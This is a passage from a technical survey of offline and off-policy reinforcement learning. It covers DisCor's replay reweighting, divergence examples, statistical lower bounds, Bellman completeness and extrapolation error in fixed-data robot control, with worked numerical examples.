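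The step in the preprint's proof that limits how fast the parameters can grow is wrong as printed, so the theorem needs a different proof. The step uses only properties that a look-up table also has, so it would imply the same slow rate for a table. But a table learns this tree in H rounds whatever the weights, as long as none is zero. The general idea has better support than the rate. In the numerical tree above, where one can check every step, the number of rounds grows roughly in inverse proportion to how often the agent reaches the winning leaf.

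### Experiments with every transition supplied

The main evidence comes from small environments, mostly grids of 16 by 16 squares, in which Kumar and colleagues could compute Q∗ exactly. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on every transition in the environment and varied only the weight on each transition. Because the data were complete, any failure had to come from how the learner used them. They tracked the average gap between the learner's estimates and Q∗ over the state-action pairs that the current policy visits.

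With the current policy's visits as weights, this error fell quickly and then levelled off well above zero, and the policy stayed poor. Replay-buffer weights led to stagnation less often, but the error jumped several times, sometimes after the policy had become nearly optimal. In a grid with sparse rewards, the agent made little progress.

The published version adds two comparisons in which the error fell smoothly. In one, Kumar and colleagues weighted all pairs equally. In the other, they kept the current policy's weights but replaced the network with a table. In these runs, the failure occurred only with both shared parameters and uneven weights.

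In the published NeurIPS reviews of *DisCor* (2020), one referee objected that extra updates can increase the error in a table too, if rewards or transitions are random. This is true of a learner that updates from single noisy samples, but these runs had no sampling noise. Another referee asked whether the problem came from rare visits or from a correlation between the estimates and the data they helped select. Equal weights remove both, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. The numerical tree suggests that rare visits are enough, since its weights never change.

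Kumar and colleagues also found that state-action pairs with more visits tended to have a smaller Bellman error after the update, but often an increase in their error against Q∗. The correlations are tiny, on a plot whose axis ends at 0.0001, so this is weak support, and the learning curves are better evidence.

### Reweighting the replayed data

An agent cannot simply work upwards from the leaves, because it doesn't know which of its targets are accurate. Kumar and colleagues start by deriving ideal weights, which are large where an update would change the estimate a lot and also leave it close to Q∗. These depend on Q∗ itself, so their algorithm, DisCor (short for distribution correction), replaces the unknown error with an estimate from a second network, Δ. Each step of training goes as follows:

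1. The agent acts, adds the new transitions to its replay buffer and draws a batch from the buffer.
2. For each transition, it computes the usual target, y = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), from an older copy of its value network.
3. It computes a target for the error network, |Q(s, a) − y| + γΔ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action with the highest estimated value.
4. It gives the transition a weight proportional to exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ).
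5. It fits Q to the targets y with these weights, and fits Δ to its own targets without them.

The rule for Δ resembles the value-error formula, except that it uses the absolute values of the Bellman errors, so they cannot cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that Δ plus a term for how far the agent's past policies were from the best one eventually becomes an upper bound on the error against Q∗.

The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights fall as the estimated error grows. At τ = 10, a transition whose target has an estimated error of 1 after discounting gets a weight of 0.90, and one with an estimated error of 30 gets 0.05. The algorithm sets τ to a moving average of the estimated errors, so it doesn't need tuning by hand. Transitions that end an episode get full weight from the start because their targets don't include an estimate of the next state's value. Transitions further up the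 tree gain weight as the estimates below them improve.

The error network is itself bootstrapped and trained on the unweighted buffer, so it can have the problem it is meant to detect. In Kumar and colleagues' grid experiments, a version of DisCor that used the true errors did better than DisCor itself, but DisCor still did better on average than the current policy's weights, replay-buffer weights or equal weights.

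Reweighting can help only with transitions that are in the buffer. A weight of 1,000 makes up for a winning leaf that turns up once in a thousand transitions, but no weight can make up for one that never turns up. The error network can't help either, because it has never been trained on the missing pair. In the two-state dataset, Δ at the second state is as arbitrary as Q there, so the algorithm may give full weight to the one transition whose target is worthless. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the data the agent has collected, and suggest changing the exploration policy as future work. In a 2020 article about the research on the robotics site Robohub, *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?*, they contrast on-policy data collection with learning from a fixed dataset, where the learner cannot try an unfamiliar action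 to see what it does.

### Results in 2020

Kumar and colleagues added DisCor's weights to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard bootstrapped method for continuous actions, and tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In MT10, one policy learns ten of these tasks together. DisCor's success rate was 1.5 times that of unmodified SAC. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven of the ten tasks, and SAC on three. On a version with 50 tasks, SAC stalled for about 4 million steps in the middle of training, while DisCor kept improving.

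They also trained on six difficult Meta-World tasks one at a time, with four runs per method. DisCor learned faster or ended with a higher success rate on most of them, and on one task it was the only method that learned. A NeurIPS referee asked why DisCor's results varied so much between runs on some of these tasks.

DisCor and SAC performed about equally on ordinary simulated walking robots, with DisCor ahead on Walker2d and behind on Ant. DisCor did better when Kumar and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. They also added DisCor to a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, on three Atari games, and it usually improved both learning speed and final score. On Breakout, DisCor averaged 175 points after 60 million steps, while a DQN that used three steps of actual reward before bootstrapping averaged 37. But three-step targets also cut DisCor's score to 47,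 so much of that gap came from the targets.

These tests show more directly that the method works than that the explanation is correct. In the grids, Kumar and colleagues knew Q∗, so they could see the error fall. On the robot tasks, they measured success, which might have improved for other reasons, such as the method giving less weight to noisy targets.

### Later tests

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, compared DisCor with SAC on eight Meta-World tasks, and DisCor again did better. Their own method, ReMERN, which keeps the error network but also favours transitions that the current policy is likely to produce, did better still. Because they were promoting ReMERN, their result for DisCor against SAC is more credible than their result for ReMERN against DisCor.

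They also give a five-state example in which more accurate values slow down the search for a good policy. Going left gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Going right gives a reward of 1 and leads to the next state, and an agent that keeps going right receives a total reward of 5. Because going left ends the episode, the targets for those transitions are exact from the start, and DisCor gives them more weight. Its estimates became accurate sooner than those of unweighted updates, but it took longer to find the best policy, because that policy consists entirely of the transitions to which it gave less weight. Lower average error doesn't always help an agent tell which action is better.

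In a grid world with image inputs, Liu and colleagues found that DisCor's error network was slow to train. They replaced it with a formula based on the number of steps left in the episode, which comes close to the leaf-first order, and the values became more accurate. ReMERT, the method built on this formula, beat the alternatives on four of six simulated control tasks. It had little advantage on HalfCheetah, where episodes stop at a time limit and the number of remaining steps means little. Liu and colleagues left ReMERT out of the Meta-World comparison because the target moves between episodes, so the same state can be near the end of one episode and far from the end of another.

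Replaying experience backwards is another way to approximate the leaf-first order. The agent updates the last transition in a recorded sequence first and works backwards, so each update uses the newest estimate of what follows. *A Tighter Convergence Proof of Reverse Experience Replay* (2024) gives a theoretical guarantee for this approach. Reverse replay needs no error network, but it relies on the end of the recorded sequence being a good place to start.

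Prioritised experience replay, a much more widely used scheme, instead relies on the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a transition's estimate and its target. According to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), the agent samples transitions with larger errors more often, then scales down the updates from frequently sampled transitions to limit the bias. The size of the error doesn't depend on whether the target is right. In round 1 of the numerical tree, the gaps are 9 at the middle state, 8.1 at the root and zero at the winning leaf. Prioritised replay would therefore sample the root almost as often as the middle state, although the root's target is wrong, and would hardly ever sample the winning leaf. Kumar and colleagues found that prioritised replay did poorly on their Meta-World tasks and in grids with sparse rewards.

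Other results for prioritised replay are mixed. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) reports that favouring large temporal-difference errors sped up learning in FrozenLake, a small grid game with simple rewards. But a large error can be due to chance. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (2026) lists other known weaknesses, including sensitivity to outliers, outdated priorities and insufficient coverage. It cites DisCor as one of several competing ways to weight replayed data.

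Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) made the most careful comparison, in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*. They tested three forms of prioritised replay, though not DisCor, on a chain of 50 states with a single reward at the far end, where the order of updates should matter a great deal. All three learned faster than uniform sampling when the task was to evaluate a fixed policy with a table, but none beat it when the agent had to find a good policy for the same chain, even with a table. None learned faster than uniform sampling on four other standard control problems either, with 100 runs per method. In 2024, uniform sampling was still by far the most common choice.

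One result from Panahi and colleagues complicates the case for starting at the leaves. The simplest form of prioritised replay, much like the leaf-first order, began with the rewarding transition at the end of the chain and worked backwards. This worked well with a table, but with a neural network the value error rose sharply early in training. They suggest that frequent updates at the end of the chain also raised the network's estimates for nearby states, and that these inflated estimates then became targets for states further back. The error rose less when they computed targets from an older copy of the network and refreshed that copy less often. However, this also slowed the spread of values back along the chain, and the method ended up only slightly better than uniform sampling.

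## When broad coverage is still not enough

The learners so far failed because transitions were missing from the data or carried too little weight. Learners can also fail when coverage is broad. In the first example below, the data includes every transition in a two-state environment and the learner can represent the true values exactly, yet its estimates grow without limit. Other methods avoid that failure, but every method that learns from the same kind of data fails in the later examples.

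### Two states that share one parameter

Suppose a learner estimates the value of one state as w and the value of the next state as 2w. Every reward is zero, so the true values are zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly. The learner updates only on the step from the first state to the second. Its target is γ × 2w, so the gap between target and estimate is (2γ − 1)w, and an update with learning rate α gives

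new w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] × old w

If γ is above 0.5, the bracket exceeds 1 and w grows at every update. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket is 1.08. The second column below shows ten updates from w = 1.

| Updates | First state only | Alternating between the two states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
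| 6 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 0.11 |

After 100 updates on the first state alone, w is about 2,200. Each update moves the target further than the estimate. The first update, for example, raises the estimate by 0.08 and the target by 0.144. With a look-up table, the second state's estimate would stay fixed, and the first state's estimate would settle at 0.9 times that value.

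The third column includes the second state's transition, which ends the episode. Its target is zero and its estimate is 2w, so an update on it multiplies w by 1 − 4α = 0.6. One of these updates more than offsets six updates on the first state, but not seven. An agent that follows the policy itself passes through the second state every time it leaves the first, so its data contain equal numbers of the two transitions.

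The single transition in the first experiment is enough to determine w, because the equation w = 0.9 × 2w has only one solution, w = 0. Missing data therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Bellman residual minimisation would find this solution, since each of its updates shrinks w by 6.4%. The bootstrapped learner moves away from it because it treats the target as fixed, even though its own updates change the target.

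In a 2025 lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Hanna uses the same example, with w = 10 and γ = 0.99, and asks what happens when one part of the "deadly triad" is removed: function approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy data. In this example, removing any one of them stops the growth. Replacing function approximation with a table separates the two estimates, and replacing bootstrapping with a Monte Carlo return gives the first state a target of zero. On-policy data include the second state often enough to stop the growth.

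In the original version, which Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1996, the data are complete. The second state leads back to itself forever, and each round fits w to both states at once by choosing the new w that minimises

(new w − 2γ × old w)² + (2 × new w − 2γ × old w)²

The new w is 6γ/5 times the old one, so w grows whenever γ exceeds 5/6. At γ = 0.9 the factor is again 1.08. Coverage is excellent by the usual measure, the concentrability coefficient C. A policy that starts in the first state makes 10% of its discounted visits there and 90% in the second, while the data are split equally, so C is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the fit weighted the states by the policy's own shares of visits, the factor would be 0.92 and w would shrink to zero.

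Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that bootstrapped evaluation with a linear value function converges if states appear in the data as often as the policy visits them in the long run, and that it can diverge if their frequencies are unrelated to how the policy moves between states. In Baird's 1995 counterexample, which Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) discuss in *An Emphatic Approach to Off-policy TD Learning*, the data include all seven states, but the value function's parameters still grow without limit.

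### A lower bound for every algorithm

A different algorithm solves the w-and-2w example, so one might hope for an algorithm that always works when the features are right and the data are broad. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that none exists. They considered tasks of H steps without discounting, in which each state-action pair has a feature vector, a list of d numbers with length at most 1. They granted the learner two conditions:

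- Realizability holds for every policy, so each policy's value at each step is a weighted sum of the features.
- The data cover the features as evenly as possible. In every direction of the feature space, the average squared component of the data is 1/d, which is the highest minimum any dataset can reach.

These conditions are enough for a one-step task, where ordinary regression recovers the weights with a squared error proportional to d/n for n samples. For H steps, the theorem implies that any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. With d = 18 features, that is about 3.5 billion samples for 10 steps and 10¹⁹ for 20.

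The hard environment is small, with H levels that each have m = d/2 numbered ordinary states and one hidden state, which the data never include. Every state has two actions. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the hidden state of the next level, and the second leads to the next level's ordinary state with the same number. From a hidden state, both actions lead to the next level's hidden state. The agent starts in the hidden state of level 1.

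The first action in each of the m ordinary states has its own feature. The hidden state's feature vector is the sum of those m actions' feature vectors divided by √m, which gives it length 1. Since values are linear in the features and the m actions have equal values, the hidden state's value is √m times the value of any one of them. One level up, the first action leads to this hidden state, so the first action's value grows by a factor of √m with each level.

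For m = 9 and four levels, each factor is 3. Suppose an ordinary state in the last level pays 1/81 on average:

| Level | Ordinary state, first action | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/81 | 1/27 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The value at the start is therefore 1. If the last level's average reward is zero instead, every number in the table is zero. Only the rewards recorded at the last level distinguish the two cases. Each is +1 or −1, and the chance of +1 is 50.6% in the first case and 50% in the second. Telling these chances apart takes on the order of 81² = 6,561 records, and each extra level multiplies that number by 9.

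Wang and colleagues also trace how the error grows in the most natural method, which fits the last level by least squares and then works backwards, using each fit to compute targets for the level before. If its estimates for the last level's ordinary states are all too high by 0.001, its estimate for the hidden state is too high by 0.003, and the error triples at each level. After ten levels the error is about 59, although the true value is either 0 or 1. The method is unbiased, so the errors would average out over many datasets, but the estimate from any one dataset may be far off.

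The coverage condition in this theorem concerns features, not states. The four-level example has only 40 states, and an agent that could act would settle the question on its first step, when it would receive a reward of either 2/3 or 0. If the learner could collect new rollouts to compute its regression targets, it could also find a good policy with a number of samples polynomial in d and H.

With a fixed dataset, the least-squares method is safe when the policy's features resemble the data's. Wang and colleagues bound its squared error by a product of ratios, one for each of the H steps, that compare the features it must make predictions for with those it was trained on. Over ten steps, the product is about 2.6 if each ratio is 1.1, and 1,024 if each is 2.

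### When the next state cancels the data

Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a better dataset would solve the previous problem, since records spread evenly over all the pairs would include the hidden states. He asks whether a good dataset always exists, and his answer rests on what a Bellman equation reveals about the weights θ of a linear value function. If a pair has features φ and the pair that follows has features φ⁺, the equation is

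(φ − γφ⁺) · θ = r

In ordinary regression, a record gives information about θ in the direction φ. Here it gives information in the direction φ − γφ⁺, and the second term can cancel part of the first. Take γ = 0.9 and two recorded pairs with features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which are ideal for regression because they are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose the pairs that follow have features (0.667, 0) and (0.889, 0). Subtracting 0.9 times these leaves (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.6). The first weight drops out of both equations, so more records of the same pairs would not determine it.

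*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) cites a two-state example by Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) in which the data cover every feature direction, yet even infinitely many samples are not enough to find the best policy. To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a learner estimates the values of two states as w and 2w, with γ = 0.5. The first state leads to the second with no reward, and the second leads back to itself and gives an unknown reward r at each step. The true values are r and 2r, so w = r represents them exactly. If the learner has data from the first state alone, its only equation is w = 0 + 0.5 × 2w, which holds for every w. The data give no information about r, even though they cover the only feature direction.

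Zanette's theorem allows the best possible choice of data. Someone who knows the whole class of problems, but not which one the learner will face, decides in advance which state-action pairs to record. The learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities for each recorded pair, so the data contain no noise. In the problem of finding a good policy, one action has a guaranteed value of ½. The other actions are points in a d-dimensional ball with nonnegative coordinates. Their rewards are zero except, possibly, in a small region around an unknown direction. If the rewards there are positive, an agent that keeps choosing the best action in the region receives 1 − γ at every step, for a total value of 1. Otherwise, all of these other actions have a value of zero.

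The dataset must include an action from this region, wherever it lies, and the number of records needed to guarantee that grows exponentially with d. For d = 21 and γ = 0.99, Zanette's bound exceeds 10 trillion records. A learner with no record from the region cannot tell the two cases apart, and whichever action it picks loses ½ in one of them.

An online agent needs only d + 1 policies. The chance that the episode continues depends on how closely the chosen action matches the unknown direction, so d trial actions are enough to find the direction, and one more shows whether the region gives reward. An offline learner can work out the direction from its data in the same way and identify which record is missing, but it cannot collect that record.

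Exact feedback would remove the difficulty in a task with a fixed number of steps, because a learner could determine every value by recording d pairs for each of the H steps and working backwards from the last. Wang and colleagues' problem is hard because extrapolating to the hidden states magnifies small statistical errors at each level, whereas in Zanette's problem bootstrapping leaves the equations with more than one solution.

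### When the data include too much

Both lower bounds involve data that miss state-action pairs a policy can reach. In Zanette's class of problems, no dataset has a finite concentrability coefficient for all policies. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that a finite coefficient, together with realizability, would still not be enough, and Foster and colleagues proved it. In their construction, the data cover every pair that any policy can reach, with a coefficient of at most 16 at every time step. The learner has only two candidate value functions, and one of them is exactly right for every policy. The number of samples it needs still grows at least in proportion to S^(1/3), where S is the number of states.

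The agent makes one decision that matters. The safe action leads to a state with a known reward. The risky action leads to a random member of a hidden subset of intermediate states. From there the agent moves to a final state, either X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or Y, which gives no reward. No policy can reach the intermediate states outside the hidden subset. Those states lead to Y or to a third final state, Z, which no policy can reach either.

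The environment belongs to one of two families. The learner has to find out which:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable one leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable one leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Records from intermediate states that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Records that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
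| Records that end in Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Apart from a common factor, the safe action is worth 3/8, and the risky one is worth 1/4 in the first family and 1/2 in the second, so the right choice depends on the family. But the data are drawn evenly from all intermediate states, reachable or not, and this mixture produces the same overall frequencies in both families. Although the reward at Z would identify the family, the data contain no record from Z. Leaving out Z doesn't raise the coefficient, because no policy visits Z.

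Records from the start state show some of the reachable states, since the risky action leads only to those. To use this information, the learner has to find the same states in the records of what happens next. When there are many intermediate states, a small dataset contains few such matches. The learner also can't use the value functions to tell reachable states from unreachable ones, because the reward at Z makes them equally valuable.

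Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, meaning that the dataset includes states that no policy can reach, and these states create misleading correlations. If the data contained only reachable intermediate states, 25% of the records would end in X in one family and 50% in the other, and a few dozen records would usually be enough to tell the families apart. An online agent gets such records by trying the risky action repeatedly, and the number of attempts it needs does not depend on S.

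The proof shows that success requires at least about S^(1/3)/20 samples, where S is the number of states. That is only 5 samples for a million states, but the bound grows without limit as S increases, even if the coefficient, the discount factor and the number of candidate functions stay the same. So no guarantee can depend on those three quantities alone.

Unreachable states may seem artificial because data collected by running a policy cannot contain them, so Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem for data from a mixture of policies. They replaced Z with further layers of intermediate states, so that every state is reachable but the final, revealing one is extremely rare. The number of samples needed then grows at least as fast as the smallest of three quantities: roughly S^(1/3), 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). The second quantity is only 4 at C = 64 but about a million at C = 640, so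 the theorem gives a strong bound only when the coefficient is large.

Both constructions depend on random transitions. If each state-action pair always leads to the same next state, minimising the Bellman error succeeds with realizability and a finite all-policy coefficient, because chance no longer adds to the squared gaps in the data. Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability is also enough under stronger coverage, where the data cover every state that can follow any pair, including pairs no policy reaches. In the example, the data would then have to include Z.

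### What Bellman completeness restores

The other option is to assume more than realizability about the function class. Bellman completeness requires the class to contain the Bellman update of each of its members. Each round of fitted Q-evaluation regresses towards the Bellman update of the previous estimate, so completeness guarantees that the class contains the correct answer for every round, whereas realizability guarantees only that it contains the final answer, the true value function.

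All the failures above break this condition. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, the update turns (w, 2w) into (2γw, 2γw), but the only pair of equal numbers in the class is (0, 0). In Wang and colleagues' environment, the hidden states' rewards are set to make the true values linear in the features, but updating a wrong linear estimate generally gives a function that is not linear in them.

The function class in Foster and colleagues' construction would have to be far larger to contain the result of every Bellman update. Applying the second family's Bellman update to the first family's value function gives values three times as high at reachable states as at unreachable ones, so each possible set of reachable states produces a different function. With 40 intermediate states, a quarter of them reachable, there are about 848 million such sets.

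When completeness does hold, the error bound no longer involves the number of states. For a policy with true value J and estimated value Ĵ, Jiang and Xie give the standard form, which holds with probability 1 − δ up to a constant factor:

|Ĵ − J| ≤ Vmax/(1 − γ) × √(C × log(|F|/δ) / n)

Here Vmax is the largest possible value, |F| is the number of candidate functions and n is the number of transitions. The proof has three steps:

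1. By the value-error formula, the error in the policy's score is 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error over the policy's visits.
2. Moving from the policy's visits to the data costs at most a factor of √C in the root-mean-square Bellman error.
3. The chosen function's root-mean-square Bellman error on the data is at most about Vmax × √(log(|F|/δ)/n).

The third step relies on completeness. The squared gaps in the data reflect both Bellman error and chance, and the learner can subtract the part due to chance only if its function class contains the Bellman update of the function it is testing.

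Suppose rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.9, C = 16, δ = 0.05, and there are a thousand candidate functions. With a million transitions, the right-hand side of the bound is about 1.3, while values can be as high as 10. At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 126, while values can only be as high as 100, so the bound guarantees nothing until the dataset is much larger.

This bound applies to evaluating one policy. The classical guarantees for finding the best policy require all-policy coverage. Fitted Q-iteration is the version of the method with a maximum in its target. Under all-policy coverage and completeness, it finds a near-optimal policy with a number of samples polynomial in C, 1/(1 − γ), the logarithm of the number of functions and the inverse of the permitted loss.

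Completeness is hard to aim for because a larger class may satisfy it less well. In ordinary regression, a richer model never makes the best available fit worse. In the w-and-2w example, the class containing only w = 0 is complete, the larger class of all multiples (w, 2w) is not, and a table, which contains every pair of numbers, is complete again. Jiang and Xie note that this makes it hard to choose a model in offline learning.

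The structure of some environments guarantees completeness. In a linear Markov decision process, for example, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, so the Bellman update of any function is also linear in those features.

Linear evaluation can also succeed without completeness. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses LSTDQ, which solves the averaged Bellman equations directly instead of repeating a regression. LSTDQ needs only realizability and a suitable kind of coverage. The paper measures coverage by predicting from the data how the features would evolve, then checking whether the data contain the resulting directions. With a table, this measure depends on the familiar ratio of visits to data, and with completeness it reduces to the standard measure for linear functions.

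In the w-and-2w example with data from the first state alone, LSTDQ solves (1 − 2γ)w = average reward. If noise makes the average reward 0.01 instead of zero, w is −0.0125 at γ = 0.9, which is nearly right, but −0.5 at γ = 0.51. At γ = 0.5 the equation has no unique solution. LSTDQ does not diverge as repeated updates do, but it becomes less accurate as the next state's discounted features cancel more of the current state's features.

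### Completeness with partial coverage

All-policy coverage is a demanding requirement for a fixed dataset, but Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that covering only the best policy is not enough, even with completeness. Their example has four candidate functions, which satisfy both realizability and completeness, and a coverage coefficient of at most 2 for the best policy.

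The agent first chooses between actions u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, and the other gives the same reward with probability ½ + Δ, where Δ is small. The action with the higher expected reward leads to a random state in a large group B, and the other leads to a random state in a large group A. Each group then leads to its own final choice. After group B, action z gives a reward of 1. After group A, z gives 0, while one of two other actions, x and y, gives 1 and the other gives −2. The data contain only action z at both final choices.

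An agent that knew the whole environment could collect 1 at the end of either group, so the true values of u and v differ only by Δ. But a learner that has never seen x or y should not risk playing them, so it needs to reach group B, where z collects the 1. If it picks u or v at random and then plays z, it loses about ½ on average, however small Δ is.

To find out which action leads to group B, the learner can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 at Δ = 0.01. Alternatively, it can look for a state that appears both in a record of the first step and in a record of the second, and such matches are rare until the dataset reaches about √S samples. For an average loss of at most ε, Liu and colleagues show that the number of samples is at least of the order

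(1/ε) × min(√S, 1/Δ²)

The learner can know Q∗ almost exactly and still not know which policy is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore separate the error in estimating values from the difficulty of making a good decision under the remaining uncertainty. The decision is easier when the best action is clearly better than the rest, or when there is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Pessimism, which lowers value estimates where data are thin, does not specify which uncertainty to guard against. A later section covers pessimistic methods.

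### From worst cases to practice

Each lower bound means that every algorithm fails in some environment that meets the stated conditions, but the bounds don't establish how often such environments occur. Several of the constructions depend on precisely chosen numbers. Foster and colleagues set the reward at Z so that two kinds of state have equal values, and Wang and colleagues give each hidden state exactly the reward that keeps all values linear. Changing those numbers would usually break realizability, so the theorem would no longer apply, even though the problem might be no easier.

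The practical evidence for divergence is more direct. Jiang and Xie describe it as common in deep reinforcement learning, and it happened in some of Fujimoto and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs. The two-state example does not predict when a large network will diverge, because its single parameter forces the two estimates to change together, while a network can adjust them partly independently. Hanna tentatively suggests that off-policy updates may be safe when the behaviour and target policies are close, because they then visit similar states.

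The format of the data also matters. In most of these theorems, the learner receives separate transitions in no particular order, whereas real logs usually contain whole episodes. In Foster and colleagues' first construction, complete episodes that include the risky action would show directly how often it leads to X. Foster and colleagues left open whether episodes would help in general. Under partial coverage, Liu and colleagues' 2026 result extends to episodes, with a bound that also includes a 2^H term, so the difficulty remains in that case when tasks are long.

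Neither the positive nor the negative results settle how well a network learns from a million recorded steps of a simulated robot, so this has to be tested by experiment. Foster and colleagues' constructions do not describe such robots, because the simulated physics is deterministic. The standard bound usually gives no guarantee either, because continuous actions tend to make the concentrability coefficient infinite.

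## A simulated hopping robot trained on fixed data

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) tested whether a network can learn to control a robot from recorded data alone. Its main example was Hopper, a simulated leg that has to hop forward without falling over. Hopper is still a standard test, used for instance in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026).

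At each step the agent sets the torque at three joints, and each torque can take any value within a range. Searching through infinitely many actions for the best one is impractical, so the learning method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains two networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a). The actor outputs one action for each state, and training pushes that action towards whatever the critic rates highest. The target for a recorded transition is

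r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the actor's choice in s′

The actor's choice stands in for the maximum in ordinary Q-learning. Nothing requires it to resemble an action in the data.

### Three datasets

In each experiment, one DDPG agent acted, and a second one, with its own random starting weights, learned from the first agent's data without ever acting.

- For the "final buffer" dataset, the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions, and the second agent then received the whole history. This tested whether large and varied data are enough.
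- In the "concurrent" experiment, both agents trained at the same time from one shared store of transitions, but only the first chose actions, with light noise. This kept the algorithm and the data the same for both.
- For the "imitation" dataset, a fully trained agent supplied a million transitions. This tested data that were good but narrow.

Fujimoto and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. To check the critic, they took 100 state-action pairs from the data, ran the current policy from each to the end of the episode, and compared the rewards with the estimates.

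The second agent did much worse than the first on all three datasets. On the final buffer's varied data, its value estimates were highly unstable, which lowered its returns. On expert data, it did not learn to hop at all. It soon moved away from the expert's actions towards actions whose values its critic overestimated, and its value estimates diverged.

The concurrent result is the most informative because it rules out bad data as the explanation. Both agents ran the same algorithm on the same transitions, and the first became competent, yet the second did far worse in every trial. The second agent's value estimates also diverged, while the first's stayed stable.

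The first agent got corrective feedback because it tried the actions it overrated and the results went into the shared data. If the second agent overrated an action that the first never took, nothing corrected the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that a difference in the two agents' starting policies is enough to cause the gap. The comparison doesn't distinguish between actions that are missing from the data and actions that are only rare. The next section covers experiments with Atari agents that test whether bootstrapping is the root cause.

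DDPG can learn from fixed data when the task is small enough for the data to cover it. It succeeded on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, with only 5,000 steps of random actions as data.

### How an unseen action spoils the estimates

The error gets into the critic in four steps:

1. The learner draws a recorded transition and needs a value for the next state.
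2. The actor supplies the action that the critic rates highest there, which may be one that nobody took in any similar state.
3. The critic returns a number for that action anyway. The number depends on the shape of the network and on data from other actions.
4. The learner trains the recorded pair towards a target containing this number, so the error passes to a pair that is in the data, and later to the pairs that lead to it.

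In a simple example, a robot in a certain posture can apply no torque, half torque or full torque. Half torque gives a reward of 1 and brings the robot back to the same posture one hop later. No torque also brings it back, but gives no reward. Full torque topples the robot, which ends the episode with no reward. At γ = 0.9, the true value of half torque is 10, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. No torque is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and full torque is worth 0. The data contain many records of no torque and half torque, but none of full torque.

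Suppose the critic's estimate is a linear function of torque and starts out correct for both recorded actions. The line through their values, 9 and 10, gives 11 at full torque. In each round, the learner uses the highest of the three estimates to compute targets for the two recorded actions, then refits the line.

| Round | No torque | Half torque | Full torque (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
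| 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| Limit | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| True value | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The final estimates satisfy both recorded equations, since 0.9 × 20 = 18 and 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. But they are about twice the true values, and an agent that follows them applies full torque and falls. More records of the first two actions would not change the estimates.

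The estimates settle because the line's estimate for full torque is always exactly 1 above its estimate for half torque. If the critic's estimate for full torque were instead 20% higher than for half torque, each round would multiply the half-torque estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and add 1, so the estimates would grow without limit.

An estimate of 5 for full torque would also have been wrong, but harmless, because the maximum would not have selected it. So errors that are too low as often as too high still push the values up. Suppose two unseen actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The higher of the two estimates averages 11. With ten such actions, the highest averages almost 12. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that the maximum selects the optimistic error and bootstrapping spreads it.

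With continuous actions, the overrated action is often an extreme one, as in the example. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), the recorded actions averaged about 60% to 80% of the largest possible size, while the actions that a trained critic rated highest were almost always at the edge of the allowed range. Layer normalisation, a common way of restraining a network's outputs, did not prevent this.

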